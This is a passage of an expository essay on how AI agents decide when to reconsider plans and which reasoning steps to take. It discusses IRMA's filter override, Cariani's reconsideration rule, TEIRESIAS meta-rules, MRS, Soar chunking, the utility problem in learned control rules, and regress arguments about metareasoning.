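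Compiling is limited because the compiler has to prepare for situations that may never arise. When there are too many situations to prepare for, Kaelbling and Rosenschein run a planner alongside the circuit and add a rule for using it. If the robot has a plan for reaching a room, it takes the first step. If it has no plan and time is running out, it drives toward the room. Otherwise it sits still and waits for the planner.

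This rule controls how long the robot deliberates, but it depends on a test for whether time is running out, which the programmer has to supply. Kaelbling and Rosenschein acknowledge that it is hard to decide whether to act on a plan known to be imperfect or keep planning, but they reply that many everyday activities need only a simple plan, if any. The planner also restarts whenever a condition its plan depends on becomes false, so if the world changes too fast, it may never finish, and the robot will act on reflex throughout.

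### Plans that limit further reasoning

The architecture in Bratman and colleagues' paper, which later researchers named IRMA, leaves more for the agent to work out at run time. The agent weighs options, but its existing plans determine which ones. These plans consist of intentions, or commitments to act in certain ways. A separate plan library holds recipes that the agent knows but has not adopted.

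Intentions direct reasoning by giving the agent specific problems to solve. Someone who intends to read a certain book today has to get hold of it, and can consider whether to buy or borrow it without reviewing everything else they could do today. Plans usually start out incomplete, and the agent fills in details as needed. The architecture's means-end reasoner proposes ways to complete a plan. It can run at any time, but must run once the plan is in danger of failing for lack of detail. The agent therefore has a deadline for reasoning about the plan and doesn't have to calculate the value of that reasoning.

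Intentions also exclude options. Once the agent intends to be at a meeting, it need not consider anything that would keep it away. New options come from the means-end reasoner and from an opportunity analyser, which responds to changes in the surroundings. A *compatibility filter* removes those that conflict with the agent's plans. Leaving plans incomplete keeps the filter from excluding too much. An agent that plans to spend all its cash on lunch can still plan to buy a book, because it might use a credit card. The two plans conflict only if the agent has already decided to pay for the book in cash.

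The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest checking for simple kinds of conflict, such as two actions that overlap in time and place. Efficient algorithms for this exist in many cases. They also allow for errors in filtering. A "leaky" filter lets through some options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a "clogged" one blocks some that don't.

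The last component, the *filter override*, keeps the agent from ignoring emergencies and unexpected opportunities that conflict with its plans. It lists conditions under which the agent should reconsider, and checks each new option against them at the same time as the compatibility filter runs. If an option conflicts with the agent's plans but meets one of these conditions, the agent suspends the relevant intention and weighs it against the new option, though it may still keep the original plan. If a conflicting option meets none of the conditions, the agent carries on without deliberating.

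### When caution and boldness pay

Bratman and colleagues call the agent *cautious* when a conflicting option triggers the override and *bold* when it doesn't. They illustrate both with Rosie, a repair robot that arrives with a new picture tube for a faulty terminal. Rosie stops to reconsider in the three cases described earlier, but in the other three it finds a spare tube of a slightly different kind at the site and ignores it.

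| **Case** | **What Rosie finds** | **What Rosie does** | **Effect of deliberating** | **Verdict** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | The contrast is off | Reconsiders | Rosie switches to a far cheaper repair | Caution pays |
| 1b | The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders | Rosie switches, but the gain is smaller than the cost of deliberating | Caution doesn't pay |
| 2 | The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders | Rosie keeps the original plan | Caution doesn't pay |
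| 3 | A spare tube, worse than Rosie's own | Carries on | Rosie would have kept the plan | Boldness pays |
| 4a | A slightly better spare that is easy to assess | Carries on | Rosie would have switched and come out ahead | Boldness doesn't pay |
| 4b | A slightly better spare, but assessing it would displace important work | Carries on | Rosie would have switched and lost more than it gained | Boldness pays |

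Rosie fits an inferior tube in both 4a and 4b, and would have chosen the other one after deliberating. Bratman and colleagues count only 4a as an error. In 4b, deliberating and then switching tubes would have been worse overall than carrying on, so that case does not count against the robot's design.

The verdicts depend on how each case turns out, which Rosie can't know when the case arises. At that moment, cases 1b and 2 may look alike, and so may the three cases with the spare tube. The override has to respond to what Rosie can see without much thought, so it will treat cases that look alike the same way.

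### Setting the override

The designer must choose how sensitive to make the override, and an invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose Rosie meets 100 options that conflict with its plans. Deliberating about each one uses time worth 2. For 28 of them, deliberation would lead to a change of plan that saves 10, and for the rest it would change nothing. The override detects only a rough sign of an option's merit, such as a small, medium or large difference in price. Switching is worthwhile for 5 of the 50 options with a small difference, 9 of the 30 with a medium difference and 14 of the 20 with a large difference.

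| **Price differences that trigger the override** | **Deliberations** | **Wasted deliberations** | **Missed chances** | **Net gain** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 72 | 0 | 80 |
| Medium and large | 50 | 27 | 5 | 130 |
| Large only | 20 | 6 | 14 | 100 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 28 | 0 |

As the override becomes less sensitive, Rosie wastes fewer deliberations but misses more chances. Each extreme setting avoids one kind of error completely, but both do worse than the settings in between. At the best setting, Rosie still makes both kinds of error, and more than half of its deliberations change nothing.

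Bratman and colleagues say the designer should, other things being equal, make the bad cases as rare as possible. When some errors do more harm than others, the designer also has to weigh the harm. In the example, the "large only" setting produces the fewest errors (20), but it gains less than the "medium and large" setting (32 errors) because a missed chance loses 8 and a wasted deliberation loses only 2.

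The best setting also changes with the circumstances. If Rosie is busy and each deliberation uses time worth 4, it should reconsider only when the price difference is large. If each deliberation still uses time worth 2 but each good switch saves 30, Rosie should reconsider every time. A designer who fixes the override in advance therefore has to guess how busy the robot will be and how much its discoveries will be worth. Later simulations of bold and cautious agents found that the best setting also depends on how fast the world changes.

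A more informative sign would reduce both kinds of error. For example, Rosie could check the age of the tube as well as the price to avoid some cases like case 2. But every extra check takes time for every option, including the many Rosie will reject, and a thorough enough set of checks would amount to deliberation.

### Could a filter be perfect?

Bratman and colleagues say that no architecture can guarantee that an agent will avoid the bad cases. They add in a footnote that if an agent's override triggered only when a change of plan was worthwhile, the agent might as well adopt the new option without deliberating.

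This shows only that a perfect override would make deliberation redundant, not that one is impossible. Ruling it out also requires assuming that the override is much simpler than deliberation and that no such simple test always gives the right answer. That is plausible for most practical decisions but not for all. If the option with the lower price is always better, comparing prices is both a perfect filter and a complete method of deciding, so the agent doesn't need two stages.

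The argument also works best for a single new option. If two new options both beat the current plan, a perfect override would trigger for both. Deliberation would still be useful for choosing between them, but the agent would no longer need it to decide whether to change the plan.

### Letting the agent adjust its own thresholds

If no fixed setting suits every situation, the agent might change the setting as it goes. Bratman and colleagues suggest in another footnote that an agent should raise the thresholds in its override if it finds it is spending too much time on fruitless deliberation, and lower them if it notices too many missed opportunities. This requires little more than keeping a tally, so the agent need not calculate the value of each deliberation.

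The two errors are not equally visible to the agent. It knows when it has deliberated and changed nothing, but when it ignores an option, it usually doesn't find out what deliberation would have shown. Bratman and colleagues say the designer or another observer may be able to determine this. In the example above, a Rosie that reconsidered only for large price differences would see its 6 wasted deliberations and none of its 14 missed chances. If it adjusted its override using only the errors it saw, it would become even bolder. To correct this, it could occasionally deliberate about an option the override would normally reject. Only 14 of the 80 rejected options are worth switching to, so most of these checks would be wasted too.

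*Metacognition for Dropping and Reconsidering Intentions* (Josyula, Anderson and Perlis, 2005) describes another way to build an agent that is neither always bold nor always cautious. A monitoring process labels each intention as achievable, unachievable or achieved. The agent acts only on achievable intentions and drops the others. For example, if someone wrecks the car on Friday, an agent that meant to wash it on Saturday should drop that intention. If the radio doesn't work, an agent that wanted music can form a new intention to use the CD player. Josyula and colleagues expect the agent to behave boldly when it has many intentions and little time to reason about them, and cautiously when it has few intentions and more time.

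Bratman and colleagues leave open how an agent should check its plans as its beliefs change, and this monitoring fills that gap. But it doesn't replace the override. Rosie could still replace the tube after finding that the contrast is off. The reason to reconsider is that there is now something better to do, and a test of whether the old plan can still succeed won't reveal that.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman returns to the subject and discusses a "two-tier" view, on which consequences justify an agent's general habits of reconsidering, and those habits justify what it does in a particular case. He defends a restricted version of this view for reflective human planners but conjectures that an unrestricted version may suit the design of artificial agents better. On such a view, a designer should judge Rosie's override by its results over many repairs, so one wasted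 deliberation, or even one missed bargain, would not show that the setting was wrong.

### What should trigger reconsideration?

Bratman and colleagues describe what the override has to do but don't say which conditions it should contain. Cariani (2024) argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that later researchers have not specified these conditions satisfactorily. Cariani wants a principle that is precise enough to program, applies to any task and takes little or no computation to use. It should also work for agents that have no special faculty for reasoning about their own reasoning.

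Many of the proposals Cariani examines come from work on Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by filling holes. In the original version, the agent fills a hole by pushing tiles into it, and new holes keep appearing. Martha Pollack, one of the designers of Rosie's architecture, and Marc Ringuette had their agent reconsider when a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than the current one. Cariani objects that this rule is too specific to the task. An agent might only need to reach a certain total as soon as possible. If it needs 5 more points and is heading for a distant hole worth 10, it should consider a 5-point hole that opens beside it, but under this rule it would ignore the new hole because it is worth fewer points.

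David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used rules based on time. A cautious agent reconsiders at every clock tick, an intermediate one after a fixed number of ticks, and a bold one only after it has carried out its current intention. Cariani would prefer to call the last kind "stubborn", since changing one's plans can also be bold. These rules apply to any task, but Cariani finds them too coarse because the reason to reconsider is a change in the surroundings or the agent, not the passage of time itself.

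The points rule could apply to any task if it compared the overall desirability of the two options, but it would then save almost no reasoning. The override would have to work out the overall desirability of every option, which is what deliberation is for.

Cariani also examines a rule that Martijn Schut, Michael Wooldridge and Simon Parsons present as metareasoning. Their Tileworld agent estimates what deliberation would offer and compares the estimate with its distance from the hole it intends to fill. The estimate is the agent's average distance from all the squares on the board, divided by the number of holes it thinks have appeared since it last deliberated. Suppose the intended hole is 5 steps away and the average distance is 8. With one new hole, the estimate is 8 and the agent keeps its intention. With four new holes, the estimate is 2 and the agent reconsiders.

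Cariani doubts that these figures measure the value of deliberation, since they leave out how many points the holes are worth and how near the new ones are. He also questions whether the comparison counts as metareasoning, since the agent only tests a few prominent features of its surroundings. If he is right, an agent that divides one number by another at run time can appear to be under explicit control while following a built-in rule, without estimating what a computation is worth.

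### Comparing options one dimension at a time

Cariani's own proposal is to compare options on single factors. The desirability of an option depends on several such factors, which he calls *determinants*. In Tileworld they include the points for a hole and its distance from the agent. Some determinants are *known*, meaning that the agent has a reliable value for them at almost no computational cost. The agent should reconsider when a conflicting option is much better than the current intention on at least one known determinant:

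$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current}) > \tau_{d_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is the value of an option on determinant *i*, and $\tau_{d_i}$ is a threshold that the designer sets separately for each determinant. When the current hole is worth 3 points and a new one is worth 7, the agent reconsiders if its threshold for points is below the difference of 4. The comparison excludes factors that the agent would have to investigate. The new option must also answer the same question as the current intention, such as which hole to fill next. If the agent has not yet settled that question, there is no intention to override, and the option has to wait for ordinary deliberation.

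The proposal works well in the clearest of Rosie's cases, where turning up the contrast is much cheaper and quicker than replacing the tube, and Rosie knows this with almost no calculation. A threshold on time could also separate this case from 1b, where repairing the old tube saves money but may not save time. Each check is a single subtraction, so the rule is far simpler than a full comparison.

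The override works less well when an option's advantages and disadvantages must be weighed together, because it counts only advantages. Suppose the threshold is 3 for both points and steps. A new hole that is worth 4 points more but is 40 steps farther away triggers deliberation, although the agent will almost certainly reject it. A hole worth 2 points more and 2 steps nearer doesn't trigger deliberation, although it is better in both respects. Adding determinants leads to more unnecessary deliberation, since each is another way to set off the override. Raising the thresholds to compensate makes the agent overlook more of the better options.

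Cariani holds that no override, including this one, could be a perfect predictor. For cases that points and distance miss, he suggests adding further determinants. An agent that needs a certain total could treat reaching it as a separate determinant, and the nearby 5-point hole would then trigger the override. This works only because the designer has foreseen what matters in that version of the task. The formula applies to any task, but to be useful it needs determinants and thresholds chosen for the particular one.

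Cariani also suggests that the agent could keep a rough model of its own preferences for the override, separate from the preferences it uses in deliberation. He borrows the idea from explainable AI, where a simpler program approximates the factors behind another program's decisions. Such a model could supply the determinants, but it would not set the thresholds. Cariani leaves it to future simulations to compare the rule with its rivals, in Tileworld and elsewhere.

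## Can control knowledge be written down as rules?

Cariani's override determines only whether an agent should reopen a decision. An agent that is already reasoning must also choose its next step, and experts can often give advice about that choice. For example, a doctor seeing a ten-year-old with sudden abdominal pain considers appendicitis before rare metabolic disorders. From the late 1970s, several AI programs stored such advice as rules or preferences and consulted it as they ran. These programs fall between explicit and implicit control because they represent their candidate reasoning steps and choose among them at run time, but don't calculate what each step is worth. The advice comes from a programmer or from the program's earlier experience.

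### TEIRESIAS and rules about rules

Randall Davis developed TEIRESIAS as a companion to MYCIN, a program that diagnosed infections using if-then rules. To reach a conclusion, MYCIN retrieved every rule that could support it and tried them all. In *Meta-Rules* (1980), Davis expected that trying every rule would become impossible as programs acquired more knowledge, a problem he called *saturation*. Writing narrower conditions for each rule would not solve it, because a programmer would then have to compare every new rule with all the existing ones. Davis instead let the program retrieve too many rules and gave it *meta-rules*, which advise on the order in which to try them.

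Davis illustrates this with an investment adviser modelled on MYCIN. One of its ordinary rules, RULE027, recommends Pacific Gas and Electric if the investment is long-term and low-risk and the economy is heading for a recession. Working out whether a recession is coming can take a lot of computation. If the index of leading economic indicators has been climbing for several months, a meta-rule, METARULE001, concludes with a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rules whose conditions mention a recession will not be useful.

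Suppose the program has to choose a stock while the index is climbing, and it retrieves RULE027 followed by two rules, A and B, that don't mention a recession. Before trying any of them, it looks for meta-rules attached to the goal of choosing a stock and finds METARULE001. It then searches the code of the three rules for the recession condition, finds it only in RULE027 and lowers that rule's utility. Sorting the rules by utility changes the order to A, B, RULE027. The program would have deleted RULE027 only if a meta-rule had concluded with certainty that it was useless.

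The advice concerns whether a rule is useful, not whether it is valid. If a programmer instead added "the index has not been climbing" to the conditions of RULE027, the program could never use the rule while the index was climbing, even if a recession was on the way. A meta-rule only delays the use of RULE027, just as the doctor leaves the rare disorder until last without ruling it out.

The meta-rules run on the same inference engine as the ordinary rules, and higher-level meta-rules can advise on how to use meta-rules. The program checks for higher-level meta-rules at each level until it finds none. Davis had no examples above the first level, although he hadn't looked hard for them.

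### MRS and stated preferences

MRS, which Michael Genesereth and David Smith described in 1981, chooses both what to work on and how. As Schut and Wooldridge explain, it selects a task if it prefers no other runnable task. It derives these preferences with a theorem prover that works backwards from the statement to be proved. A separate component then turns the abstract task into a procedure the computer can execute.

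For example, suppose a travel program has to find out whether someone can reach Oslo tonight. It could look for a direct flight or for a connection, and a programmer has given it a rule to prefer tasks that need a single lookup. The theorem prover combines this rule with the fact that only direct flights need a single lookup, and derives that looking for a direct flight is preferable. No other task is preferred to that one, so MRS selects it. The method component turns "find a direct flight" into a search of the timetable by destination, and the program runs the search.

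The selection rule uses only the programmer's order of preference among tasks. If the programmer has stated no preference between two tasks, both qualify, however different their likely results. If the preferences run in a circle, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, none of the three qualifies. MRS can also use the probability that a proof starting with a given step will succeed, which brings it closer to estimating the step's value. But a step that is likely to succeed may still take too long or prove something that doesn't affect what the agent does.

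### Soar: when the preferences run out

John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell built Soar to reason about any decision its stored knowledge failed to settle. Soar works on a problem by applying *operators*, which change one state of the problem into another. At each decision, every rule that matches the current state contributes its preferences among the operators. If these preferences don't settle the choice, Soar has reached an *impasse* and creates a subgoal to resolve it.

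For example, Soar was used on the Eight Puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. Suppose the blank square is in the middle of the top row, where tile 2 belongs, and tile 2 is directly below it. Three tiles could move into the blank. A stored rule rejects the tile that has just moved, since moving it back would undo the last step, but no rule chooses between tile 2 and the remaining tile.

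Soar is now at an impasse between two moves. In the subgoal, it tries each one on an internal copy of the board. Moving tile 2 puts it where it belongs, and the other move doesn't put any tile in place. If Soar's knowledge of the puzzle favours getting tiles into place, the subgoal produces a preference for moving tile 2, which ends the impasse.

Soar then stores what it has worked out as a new rule, or *chunk*. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presents this as a general way of learning from experience with goals. The chunk's conditions are the features of the situation that the reasoning in the subgoal relied on, and its action is the resulting preference. When those features next occur together, the chunk supplies the preference at once, and Soar moves the tile without reaching an impasse or repeating the explicit reasoning behind the first decision.

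Schut and Wooldridge point out that Soar can simulate reasoning steps before choosing between them, which TEIRESIAS and MRS can't do. But Soar can't reason about uncertainty or trade accuracy for time. It could find that one line of play leads to a better position than another, but not that the improvement has a one-in-five chance of happening and isn't worth a minute's search.

### What does a rule's utility mean?

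Davis's investment adviser shows the difficulty with advice of this kind. A further meta-rule, METARULE002, applies to clients over 60 and puts rules that mention low risk before rules that mention high risk, with a strength of 0.8. Suppose the client is 65 and the index is climbing. RULE027 mentions low risk, so METARULE002 puts it before the rules for speculative stocks, but METARULE001 gives it a lower utility than those rules. Davis's program puts one rule before another if an ordering requires it or if the first rule has a higher utility, and here the two criteria conflict. A programmer could give the ordering priority, but the figures 0.8 and 0.7 don't justify that choice.

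The word "useful" is ambiguous. Davis explains that a rule with low utility will probably fail, perhaps after extensive computation. This combines the rule's chance of success with the time it takes, and the two can favor different rules. Suppose one rule takes 1 second and settles the question 30% of the time, while another takes 10 seconds and settles it 60% of the time. A programmer who takes "useful" to mean "likely to succeed" will put the slower rule first. If the program stops as soon as it has an answer, this order takes 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 seconds on average, while starting with the faster rule takes 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 seconds. If the program always runs both rules, the order doesn't affect the total time. If neither rule could change the recommendation to the client, the program should run neither.

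A designer therefore can't tell whether 0.7 is the right number without knowing how long the rules take, what they are likely to conclude and what the program will do with the answer. Russell and Wefald criticise the rule systems on these grounds. In Schut and Wooldridge's account, which draws on theirs, TEIRESIAS compares the values attached to rules but doesn't use its meta-level to describe the outcomes of running them. Furcy (1999) summarises Russell and Wefald's book *Do the Right Thing* as concluding that meta-level knowledge is knowledge of how the object-level decision procedure operates, rather than a separate kind of knowledge. On this view, "try RULE027 last" should follow from facts about RULE027 and the agent's goals. A program that stores only the conclusion can't check it against those facts or revise it when they change.

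### What the rules do well

The criticism is sound, but its standard is hard to meet. An agent that calculates the value of each step needs to know how earlier steps of the same kind turned out. The builders of a new medical program rarely have such records, but they may have a doctor who can say which diagnoses to leave until last.

Mistakes in this advice are also fairly harmless if the program only reorders its rules. A rule wrongly put last may still run, so the mistake wastes time but need not change the answer. Deleting rules is riskier, so Davis has good reason to require certainty.

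Meta-rules are also easy to maintain. In PLANNER, an earlier programming language, a programmer could attach to a goal a list of procedures to try in order. Anyone who added a procedure then had to find and edit every list it belonged on. METARULE001 picks out rules by their content, so it automatically applies to any new rule that mentions a recession. It is also attached to one goal, so the program spends no time on it while pursuing others.

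Some of Davis's advice is meant to make a program seem more familiar to its users rather than to save time. He notes that doctors gather information in a customary order, which a program can follow even if its answers are no better as a result. This is a legitimate aim, but it gives a rule's position yet another meaning. To weigh familiarity against speed, a designer would have to decide how much computing time it is worth.

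The practical evidence for meta-rules is thin. Davis completed only about a dozen, and MYCIN was still small enough to run all its rules, with no more than about 50 relevant to any goal in 1978. Davis admits that his mechanism "had somewhat the character of a solution looking for a problem". He could show that meta-rules worked in a real program, but not that they overcame saturation in one.

### When control rules slow a program down

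By the late 1980s, programs could write large numbers of control rules for themselves. PRODIGY, a planner developed at Carnegie Mellon University, did this through *explanation-based learning*. After solving a problem, it worked out why a choice had led to success and turned the explanation into a general rule for similar choices. Minton showed that it could learn from failures in the same way. For example, if a robot can't pick up a block because another block is on top of it, the program could learn to reject plans that start by picking up a covered block.

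Steven Minton and others found that adding control rules can make a planner slower. At each step of the search, the planner has to test its rules against the current state to see which apply. As the rules accumulate, these tests can take more time than the planner saves by avoiding dead ends. This became known as the *utility problem*. *Acquiring effective search control rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states that, to avoid this problem, applying the rules must save more time in total than testing them takes.

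Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, has the learner check this for itself. The value of a rule is

$$\text{Utility} = (\text{average savings} \times \text{application frequency}) - \text{average match cost}$$

where the average savings are the search time the rule saves when it applies, the application frequency is the fraction of tests in which it applies, and the match cost is the time one test takes. PRODIGY estimates these quantities from training problems and discards rules whose utility is negative. Three invented rules show how much depends on the cost of testing:

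| **Rule** | **Time per test** | **How often it applies** | **Time saved when it applies** | **Utility per test** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 ms | 5% | 100 ms | 3 ms |
| B | 8 ms | 5% | 100 ms | −3 ms |
| C | 2 ms | 1% | 100 ms | −1 ms |

All three rules give correct advice whenever they apply, but only A is worth keeping. A planner that tested B 1,000 times would lose 3 seconds. A learner therefore can't decide whether to keep a rule just by proving that it is correct.

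Soar has the same problem. A chunk's conditions can match the current state in so many ways that checking them all takes longer than the search the chunk replaced. In the worst case, the time needed to match a chunk grows exponentially even though the original search time did not. Some researchers weighed the time each rule took to match against the time it saved, as Minton did. Others limited what a rule's conditions could express, so that no chunk could become too slow to match.

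### Rules that interact

Minton's formula gives a rule's utility a meaning that a designer can test, which Davis's 0.7 lacked. But it scores each rule separately, and the effect of a rule depends on what else the planner knows. *COMPOSER*, a system for learning control rules, therefore starts from the utility of the whole planner:

$$U(\text{planner}) = -\sum_{p} \Pr(p)\,\text{Cost}(\text{planner}, p)$$

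Here $\Pr(p)$ is the probability of meeting problem *p*, and the cost is the time the planner takes to solve it. A rule's value is the change in this total when the planner adopts the rule.

Suppose a planner takes 100 milliseconds per problem on average and spends 40 of them on one useless branch of the search. Rule D cuts off the branch and takes 10 milliseconds to test, which lowers the average to 70. Rule E cuts off the same branch but takes 15 milliseconds to test, so on its own it lowers the average to 75. A learner that evaluated the rules separately would keep both. The average would then be 85, which is 15 milliseconds slower than with D alone, because the planner would be testing two rules to avoid one branch.

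Both formulas measure planning time but not the quality of the resulting plan. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, describe how a program whose learned rules supply a solution at once may miss a better one that its original, slower search could have found. For example, a robot that has learned to reach a storeroom by the main corridor may keep using that route even when it starts much nearer a side door. Minton's formula would count this as a success because the robot spends almost no time planning. If the robot valued planning by its effect on its eventual actions, it would also take the longer walk into account.

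### Learning the estimates instead of the rules

Oren Etzioni, who had worked on PRODIGY, compared chunking with *decision-analytic control*, in which an agent chooses by expected utility and cost. The two approaches learn different things from the same experience. Suppose a program can look up telephone numbers in a small local directory or a large remote one. It looks for a visitor's number in the local directory, doesn't find it, and then finds it in the remote one. A chunker may store a rule such as "for visitors, use the remote directory". A decision-analytic learner updates its records of how often each directory has the number and how long a search takes.

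Statistics and learned rules can each miss something important. Suppose the local directory lists every employee and no visitors, and half the requests are for employees. The success rate shows only that the directory works half the time, but a chunk that tests whether the person is an employee lets the program choose correctly every time. If success varies for reasons the program can't observe, no rule is reliable, but the program can still use each directory's success rate and average search time to decide which to try first.

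In *Embedding decision-analytic control in a learning architecture*, Etzioni (1991) put the estimates inside an agent that learns. The agent has several goals, may have several methods for each, and doesn't have time for everything. It chooses the option with the highest *marginal expected utility*, the utility it expects to gain per unit of cost. Suppose one goal is worth 100, and the available method has a 20% chance of achieving it at a cost of 20. The expected gain is 20, or 1 per unit of cost. Another goal is worth 12, and its method has a 75% chance of success at a cost of 3. The expected gain is 9, or 3 per unit of cost, so the agent pursues the less valuable goal first.

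The architecture records how its methods perform and uses these records to refine its estimates of utility and cost, so a programmer doesn't have to supply the numbers or assume the form of the distribution of results in advance. This answers much of the objection to Davis's meta-rules, because each number now stands for something the agent can compare with its own experience.

Etzioni kept the selection rule simple so that the agent could choose quickly, but a simple rule can choose badly near a deadline. If the costs in the example are measured in units of time and the agent has exactly 20 units left, it will spend 3 on the small goal and then have too little time for the large one. Its expected gain is 9, whereas going straight for the large goal would have given it 20. To avoid this, the agent would have to compare whole schedules instead of single options, and the number of possible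 schedules grows very quickly with the number of goals.

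## Does reasoning about reasoning only move the problem up a level?

Etzioni's agent could choose better near a deadline by comparing whole schedules, but the comparison would use time that the agent needs for its goals. The same objection applies to any method of choosing computations, and it has three versions. First, estimating the value of a computation takes time. Second, the agent needs some reason to trust its method of estimating, and then a reason to trust that reason. Third, finding the best computation may be as hard as finding the best action. An answer to one version may not answer the others, since the speed of an estimate doesn't determine whether it is sound.

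### When an estimate pays for itself

Complex decision procedures must improve the agent's actions enough to justify the resources they use, as Farquhar argues in *Incremental Search Algorithms for On-Line Planning* (2004). The harm done by taking time to think depends on the situation. In Farquhar's example of a chemical plant, it is much greater when a vessel is about to explode.

Suppose a computation always has an expected benefit of 1, and the time it takes is worth 0.4 in half of all cases and 1.5 in the other half. Running it gains 0.6 in the first kind of case and loses 0.5 in the second. An agent under implicit control can follow a fixed rule, either always running the computation or never running it. An agent under explicit control first works out which kind of case it is facing.

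| **Strategy** | **Average gain if half the cases are cheap** | **Average gain if 90% are cheap** |
|---|---|---|
| Never compute | 0 | 0 |
| Always compute | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Compute only in cheap cases, before paying for the estimate | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| The same, but with 20% of cases misjudged | 0.19 | 0.42 |

When the cases divide evenly, perfect selection gains 0.25 more per case than the best fixed rule, so explicit control is worthwhile only if it reduces the gain by less than 0.25 per case. An estimate that reduces it by 0.1 leaves a net gain of 0.20, four times the fixed rule's 0.05. When 90% of cases need little computation, perfect selection's advantage shrinks to 0.05, and the same estimate leaves the agent worse off than computing every time.

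Errors in the agent's estimates also reduce the benefit of explicit control. With the even mix, an agent that misjudges one case in five still beats the fixed rule if estimating lowers its payoff by less than 0.14. With the 90/10 mix, it loses to the fixed rule even if estimating doesn't lower its payoff at all, because it skips too many computations that were worth running. Explicit control helps most when neither fixed rule is clearly better. In this example, the margin peaks at about 0.27, when the computation is worth running in 5 cases out of 11 and both fixed rules have a payoff of zero.

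The agent could also try to decide, case by case, whether to make the estimate. No strategy can earn more than 0.30 with the even mix, and the agent already earns 0.20, so this extra level of control can add at most 0.10, the total deducted for making the estimates. In general, controlling a level that already chooses correctly can recover at most the amount deducted for running that level. If each level's deduction is much smaller than that of the level below, the agent soon reaches a level that is not worth controlling.

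The philosopher Ian Hacking answered the regress in a similar way in 1967. *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents* (Tash, 1994) examines his example, in which an agent must bet on which of two pairs of five-digit binary numbers has the larger product. The agent can guess from rough odds or do the multiplication, and its meta-level compares the work of multiplying with the expected loss from a wrong guess. The meta-level can't do the multiplication to decide whether it is worthwhile. As with a perfect filter for Rosie's options, control that already had the answer would make the computation redundant. Hacking accepted that the meta-level might need control too, but he implied that the work diminishes at each higher level until the agent can ignore it.

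Tash objects that a level can take less time to run than the one below it and still be harder to design. A rule for choosing between multiplying and guessing seems more complicated to specify than either method. There are also many possible rules, each ignoring different parts of what the agent knows, and choosing among them is harder still. Hacking's reply therefore addresses how much time an agent spends on control, but not where the control comes from.

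### Planning how long to plan

In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) include the cost of the highest level in their calculation. They consider a program that can look for a better way to solve a problem before solving it. Its total time is

$$t = t_e + t_m + t_{mm}$$

where $t_m$ is the time it spends planning the solution, $t_e$ is the time it takes to carry the solution out, and $t_{mm}$ is the time it takes to decide how to divide its effort between the two. If the aim is to finish as soon as possible, the program should plan until another minute of planning would save only one minute of execution.

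Suppose a task takes 36 minutes without planning and 36/(1 + *m*) minutes after *m* minutes of planning.

| **Planning (minutes)** | **Execution (minutes)** | **Total, excluding the decision itself** |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 3 | 14 |

The best division is 5 minutes of planning and 6 of execution. If the program needs 2 minutes to work this out, the total is 13 minutes, which is 23 fewer than starting at once. Suppose an easier task takes 4 minutes without planning, and 4/(1 + *m*) minutes to execute after *m* minutes of planning. The best division then takes 3 minutes in total, but the 2 minutes of analysis bring this to 5, a minute longer than starting at once. A program that always runs the analysis therefore saves time on average if more than 1 task in 24 is the harder kind. Horvitz and Breese make a similar comparison over an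 agent's lifetime. They average the gain from planning over the problems the agent is likely to meet, and multiply by how often it meets them.

The regress stops here because $t_{mm}$ is small and constant. For several types of problem, Horvitz and Breese derive a formula that needs only a few numbers from the program. In one of their examples, the quality of a result after *t* seconds is $1 - e^{-0.1t}$, each second of delay reduces its value by 0.04, and the formula takes 0.01 seconds to apply. The program should compute for 9.16 seconds, for a net value of 0.23. Applying the formula reduces that value by only 0.0004. If the loss per second doubles, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. In that case, an analysis longer than about 0.27 seconds would cancel the gain.

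A formula of this kind depends on an accurate description of how quickly planning shortens execution, or how quickly the program's results improve. Horvitz and Breese assume simple curves for these relationships and leave measuring the real ones to separate work. If the curve is wrong, the program will quickly compute the wrong stopping time, with no sign of the error.

Where conditions vary, a designer can make an agent more flexible by adding another level instead of relying on one formula. Rosie might have one override setting for busy days and another for quiet ones, with a higher level that counts the waiting jobs and picks the setting. A further level could adjust how that level counts jobs. But each added level is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh the extra reasoning it requires, and the highest level always follows a built-in rule that the agent does not reason about.

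### Does every method need another to justify it?

Even when an agent's estimates take little computation, one can still ask why it uses that method of estimating. In *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, Mongin (2000) credits the philosopher Gilbert Ryle with reviving the old point that any criterion for rational decisions leads to an endless series of decisions. Mongin thinks the difficulty is worst when rational choice means choosing the optimum.

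Economists face this problem when they model people who choose imperfectly. If people sometimes pick the wrong action because finding the right one takes effort, it seems inconsistent to assume that they pick the best way of deciding. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) illustrates the problem with a choice between $100 and a sum that is $0 if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is not. The chooser can pick either option at once, or first try to find out whether the number is prime. They may not know how long that would take or whether their calculator can do it, so they might look for a book of algorithms. Then they have to decide which book to buy, and so on.

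Lipman describes this as a search for a complete list of options. For a set of options *O*, let *U*(*O*) be the agent's uncertainty about them. For any uncertainty, let *D* give all the options the agent has for acting at once or for trying to reduce that uncertainty first. The list is complete when

$$O = D(U(O))$$

so that working out how to choose from the list adds nothing new to it. Mathematicians call such a set a fixed point. The regress is the series that begins with the agent's basic actions and adds ways of choosing among them, then ways of choosing among those ways, and so on.

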